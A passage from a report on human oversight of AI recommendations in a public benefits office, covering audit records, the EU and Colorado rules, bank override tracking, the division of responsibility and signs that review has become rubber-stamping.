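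Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues examined the programme in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). Because the Board had picked drafts for checking at random, the researchers could compare the later outcomes of checked and unchecked decisions. Veterans appealed against both about equally often, and the higher court was about as likely to overturn or send back the checked decisions as the unchecked ones. The researchers blame the programme's design. The lawyers were supposed to find errors, but each error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate by which the Board judged itself.

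Appeals are an imperfect measure, since only some veterans appeal and the higher court may apply stricter standards than the Board. But if the checks had caught many of the errors that matter on appeal, the checked decisions should have done better.

The benefits office can run the same comparison if it randomly picks which refusals to check. After a year, it can compare how often claimants win appeals when validators checked the refusal before the letter went out and when nobody did. If claimants win equally often in both groups, the validators are probably missing the errors that matter, however good their scores are. The office should also make sure that whoever reports the error rate isn't judged on keeping it low.

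## Audit records and responsibility for decisions

Suppose the benefits office refuses the warehouse worker's claim and she appeals eight months later. By then the payroll company has corrected its March figure, the supplier has updated the AI twice, and the caseworker has left. An auditor who opens the live file will see a claim that the current AI would approve and a refusal that makes no sense. To judge the caseworker fairly, he needs to see the claim as it appeared to her when she made the decision.

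### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

The office has to save a copy of the claim data and documents at the moment of decision, because linked records can change later. It also has to save the AI's version, recommendation and estimated chance of error, the referral threshold that day, the time, and the name of anyone who took part. The threshold is easy to forget, but an auditor may need it. If the office raised it from 10% to 11% in a busy month, a claim with a 10.5% chance of error would not have gone to a reviewer, and without the record an auditor can't tell whether the claim skipped review because of policy or a fault.

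All claims need these records, including the 8,800 a month that the AI settles without a person seeing them first. Each job also requires its own records.

| Job | Additional records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary reviewer | First view, other evidence consulted, reasons | Whether the reasons rest on evidence, and whether the recommendation changed her mind |
| Exception handler | What triggered the referral, actions taken, source of each new figure, any escalation | Whether she answered the question and had the authority to do so |
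| Validator in sign-off review | What she checked, against which document, and the result | Whether she looked at the item that was wrong |
| Validator in sampled review | How the office drew the sample, what she checked, results, claims left unchecked | Whether the sample supports the reported error rate |

If a validator can replace a long file in the sample with a short one, the reported error rate will probably fall even though no one has recorded a false result. The office should save the full list of the month's automatic decisions and the seed of its random-number generator, so that the auditor can draw the same sample again and check for missing results. If only 270 of the 300 sampled claims have results, and 4 of those were wrong, the error rate appears to be 1.5%. If 6 of the missing 30 were also wrong, the rate for the full sample would be 3.3%.

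### Two records of the same claim

The table shows two records that the office might have of the warehouse worker's claim.

| | Record of a review | Record of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Claim opened | 10:42:05 | 10:42:05 |
| Documents opened | Form, payslips for January to March | None |
| First view | "Approve if the overtime has ended" (10:51) | None |
| Recommendation to refuse appears | 10:52 | 10:42:05 |
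| Contact | Employer's payroll office, 10:55, six minutes | None |
| Reasons | "Regular income is 1,450, under the limit of 1,600. Payroll office says the March overtime was for a stock count and has ended." | "Agree with recommendation" |
| Decision | Award (11:07) | Refusal (10:42:17) |

In a monthly report, both claims would count as reviewed by a person. The first record contains a fact that the AI did not supply and that someone else can check, since the telephone log should show the call and the employer can confirm what the clerk said. It doesn't prove that the award was right, because the clerk may have been mistaken. The second record proves only that someone using the caseworker's account pressed a button. It is also good evidence that she didn't review the claim, since she opened no documents and took 12 seconds.

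The first record would be just as convincing if the caseworker had agreed with the AI. A refusal with the note "payroll office says the overtime continues until June" would also show that she had checked. Long explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because an AI tool can write two paragraphs about payslips that the reviewer never opened. An auditor can learn more by comparing 20 calls noted in case records with the telephone log than by reading 200 written explanations.

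The caseworker also has to write down her reasons when she makes the decision. If she writes them after the appeal arrives, she will probably remember mainly the considerations that support her decision. The office's software should add later corrections beside the original entry and never overwrite it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules. Thornhill asked for records, made at the time of the decision, that show what a human decision-maker actually considered. Thornhill also distinguished the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the warehouse worker's case, the payroll figure explains the AI's recommendation but not why a caseworker accepted it.

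### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides record-keeping and oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it, including by understanding its limits, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so these articles would cover the invented office if it were in the EU. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

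The logs in Article 12 mainly cover how the system operates. A log of versions, inputs, outputs and times could meet that article without recording why a caseworker agreed. Six months is also shorter than the time the warehouse worker took to appeal. An office should keep its decision records for at least as long as a claimant can challenge the decision.

Colorado's act, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision. If the act covered the benefits office, the office would hold records for 360,000 claims at any time. The records must include whatever is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, all of which concern the technology. But the act also defines meaningful human review, which an organisation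 may have to prove took place. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, know enough about the output and its limitations, and "not default to the system output".

That last requirement describes a habit, so the record of a single claim cannot prove that a reviewer meets it. An office would need records of the reviewer's decisions on many claims, preferably including deliberately inserted cases in which the AI was wrong.

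American bank supervisors relaxed their position on model risk management in April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011. The guidance recommends clear roles, documentation and monitoring, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

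A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads an application and drafts a refusal. Banks are left with the least guidance on the systems they understand least. The agencies' caution is understandable, since a supervisor can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults more easily than it can test a written argument. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

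The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model, so Robodebt's income averaging would not count as one even if a bank had used it. An office that copies the definition should extend it to cover any rule that can be used to refuse someone money.

### How banks track overrides

Lenders have decades of experience recording overrides, the cases where people depart from a score. OCC (1997) told banks to review tracking reports on their credit-scoring models, "including the performance of overrides". FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its 2007 manual for examining credit-card lenders, contains the same instruction. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance in April 2026, and SR 26-2 does not mention overrides, so a bank seeking guidance on how the practice works has to look at older or foreign documents.

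Lenders distinguish low-side overrides, which treat an applicant more favourably than the algorithm would, from high-side overrides, which treat the applicant less favourably (Asurity, *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, 2023). Suppose underwriters approve 200 applicants who scored below the cut-off, and the model predicts that 10% of them, or 20, will default. If only 8 default, the underwriters almost certainly had useful information that the model lacked, whereas if 19 default, they probably had none.

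High-side overrides are harder to assess, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that a bank with many such overrides approve a small portion of these applicants anyway and track the results. FICO sells credit scores, so it has an interest in testing the people who disagree with them, but the method is fair to both sides. A benefits office could similarly send one in ten of the refusals that overrule the AI to a second caseworker for blind review.

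FICO also advises lenders to avoid vague reason codes such as "miscellaneous". If 100 of the benefits office's 247 monthly overrides carried that code, nobody could tell whether they had a common cause. When one underwriter overrides often, FICO asks whether she misunderstands the scores or has noticed that the model is getting worse.

Some central banks require this kind of analysis. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to name the people who approve overrides and to track the results of overrides separately. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to document, justify and approve each override, and to find out whether weaknesses in the model caused it. If people frequently and materially override a model, the bank must recalibrate or replace it.

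That is a sensible response to a bad model, but it depends on reviewers noticing the model's mistakes. If an AI is wrong on 10% of claims and its reviewers correct only one error in twenty, they override just 0.5% of claims, and the model looks excellent. Override reports also omit claims on which a reviewer agreed without looking, so an office needs records of agreement and an alarm for too few overrides.

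### When records become surveillance

A log that shows which payslips a caseworker opened also shows how long she was away from her desk. A manager with a backlog could easily use it to rank caseworkers by minutes per claim, which would have the same effect as any other speed target. The ranking would also make the log unreliable as evidence, because caseworkers who know their manager counts opened documents will open every one.

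An auditor needs to know what evidence supported a decision. Keystroke recordings and webcam pictures contain almost no information about that, so the office should not collect them. It can also restrict access to the records it does keep. The auditor needs names, but a team manager can usually work with team totals and ask for one person's log only for a stated reason, such as a complaint or poor results over a hundred seeded cases. The office can delete detailed timings as soon as the law allows and keep the evidence and reasons for longer. Caseworkers should be able to read their own records and correct mistakes in them.

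Under these limits, a manager can't browse individual logs and so will be slower to notice someone who refuses claims in 12 seconds. The system could automatically alert the auditor whenever someone decides a claim without opening a document, which would catch most such cases without anyone watching the whole team.

Good records can also protect staff. If a caseworker is blamed for a wrongful refusal, the log may show that she had 160 claims that day and that the payslip would not load. Without the log, her only evidence would be her own account.

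### Who is responsible for what

An office should name one person for each of the choices that can lead to a wrong decision.

| Matter | Who is responsible | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Referral threshold | Head of the benefits service | Raises it to shorten the queue and records no reason |
| AI model | Manager who accepts the supplier's updates | Installs an update that nobody has tested on past claims |
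| Individual decision | Person with the power to make it | Refuses a claim without opening a file she had time to read |
| Caseload | Operations manager | Allows 3 minutes for claims that need 25 |
| Independent audit | Auditor who reports to the board | Fails to report that the monthly checks have stopped |

A senior manager is responsible for the threshold because setting it means choosing how many errors to accept. The FDIC likewise says that each bank sets cut-off scores according to its appetite for risk. When the benefits office raised its threshold to 11%, the AI decided 200 claims that would have gone to caseworkers. The AI would get about 21 of them wrong and caseworkers about 10, so the change causes about 11 extra wrong decisions a month, and the reviewers had no part in them.

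Formally appointing two people to oversee a system can be worse than appointing one, because each may assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they used a hiring system to test a template for documenting oversight. Their template therefore includes each overseer's authority and duties, the thresholds for acting, and the route for escalation.

An auditor needs the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls criticism by such people "effective challenge". The lawyers who warned the Australian government about Robodebt in 2014 had the expertise but evidently lacked the standing. The Federal Reserve's guidance gives internal audit the narrower task of judging whether the other checks are rigorous, without repeating them. In the benefits office, the auditor would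 redraw the validators' sample and recheck perhaps 20 of their 300 results.

In discrimination cases, Colorado's act divides fault between the company that developed the technology and the organisation that used it, according to what each did. A contract between them generally cannot shift the cost of one side's own discrimination to the other. The act's division of fault does not mention the individual reviewer, but it does not stop her employer from disciplining her.

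### The moral crumple zone

When no one has divided responsibility beforehand, the last person to touch a claim tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who chose it.

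One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. The pilots made errors, but an account that covers only those errors leaves out the designers and airlines that gave them a job in which they rarely used the skill they suddenly needed.

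Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

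If the detective knew that figure, he had good reason to look for more evidence, so the chief's complaint is partly fair. But the chief doesn't explain why the department gave its detectives such a tool. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they made that choice. He wouldn't excuse operators completely, but thinks their accountability should depend on whether the algorithm was suitable and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it.

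The benefits office can test that second condition. When the office allows three minutes for sign-off, it knows that reviewers will miss half of the AI's errors. If a newspaper reports one of those errors, punishing the reviewer who signed off on the claim would treat an expected result as a personal failing. The office could instead put a copy of the claim, with the names changed, in the queues of ten colleagues. If half of them also miss the error, the working conditions are the main cause. If all ten catch it, the office has reason to examine that reviewer's other decisions. Someone who makes up a telephone call is responsible for doing so, regardless of her caseload.

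### Green's case for justifying the algorithm first

Green wants the debate about responsibility to start before an agency adopts an algorithm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that they let agencies use doubtful algorithms because of a safeguard that mostly doesn't work. Agencies can then call an algorithm better than people and, when someone criticises it, point to the people who check it. Austria's employment service, for example, said its algorithm for assessing jobseekers was objective and precise, but also described it as only a "second opinion".

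In the first stage of his proposal, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. The first is whether the agency should use the algorithm in the decision. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the others, this depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. A well-tested AI could do most of the work of adding up a claimant's income, which needs little discretion, but judging hardship needs so much that an untested AI should have no part in it. Between these extremes, people should decide alone unless studies show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

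The second question is whether people can do the oversight the agency has planned. Green suggests testing this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job, and monitoring it after launch, including checking overrides for racial disparities. If 15 caseworkers at the benefits office had each reviewed 20 wrong recommendations before launch, the office could have estimated from the 300 results that the team caught about 50% of them, give or take 6 points. The head of service would then have known roughly how many wrong recommendations sign-off could catch before promising it to claimants.

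In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The proposal would be slow and expensive for a small office, and councillors can approve a long report as carelessly as a reviewer approves a claim. A new algorithm would also have to meet a higher standard than the process it would replace. During a long approval process, the American bail judges would have kept deciding alone, although most of them did worse than the algorithm. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways.

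His first stage is easier to defend than his second. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that researchers can test people and AI together before a health service relies on the combination. An office that can't afford a trial that large can still run 300 test claims.

### When a job needs a new name

A reviewer's job can change without anyone deciding to change it. If referrals rise from 1,200 to 2,000 a month and the office still has 500 hours for review, caseworkers have 15 minutes for each claim instead of 25, and some of them will start to approve whatever the AI proposes. The office therefore needs triggers for checking whether caseworkers are still doing the review they were assigned, separate from the triggers for suspending the AI.

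| Job on paper | Trigger | What the job may have become |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary reviewer | Median time per claim below 15 minutes for three months | Sign-off review |
| Discretionary reviewer | Agreement above 92.5% | Sign-off review |
| Exception handler | The AI issues the final decision on more than half of her referrals | Supplying facts for automated decisions |
| Exception handler | More than half of her referrals turn on hardship or conflicting evidence | Discretionary review |
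| Validator in sampled review | Letters wait until she has approved them | Sign-off review |

The agreement trigger is 1 − e/2, where e is the AI's error rate in the queue. If reviewers agree with the AI more often than this, they have made too few overrides to have corrected half of its errors. For the claims the AI refers, e is 15%, so the trigger is 92.5%. In a queue of all 10,000 claims, where e is 3%, it would be 98.5%. A fixed trigger such as 95% would be too lenient for the first queue and would set off false alarms in the second. The office has to recalculate the trigger when the AI improves, using error rates from blind re-review.

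A trigger should lead only to a check, because time per claim may fall after the office improves its forms. The auditor could plant 60 errors in the team's queues over the next month. If caseworkers catch most of them, the job can keep its title. The operations manager shouldn't decide whether the job has changed, since he may lose staff if he admits that it has.

If the check confirms the change, the office has to restore the old job or accept the new one openly. Restoring it for 2,000 referrals would take another 333 hours a month. If the office accepts sign-off instead, it can no longer tell claimants in its letters that a caseworker decided their claim. It also has to find out whether the law now treats the decisions as automated and entitles claimants to extra safeguards. Managers should judge the reviewers by their catch and false-override rates, and the head of service becomes responsible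 for the errors that a 15-minute check can be expected to miss. Claims that could lead to someone losing their home should go back to a caseworker with enough time to decide them.

A job can also grow as the office turns its simple exceptions into rules. A handler who used to check one payslip may now spend most of her day on hardship claims. She then needs about 35 minutes a claim instead of 10, the authority to decide it, and probably a higher grade.
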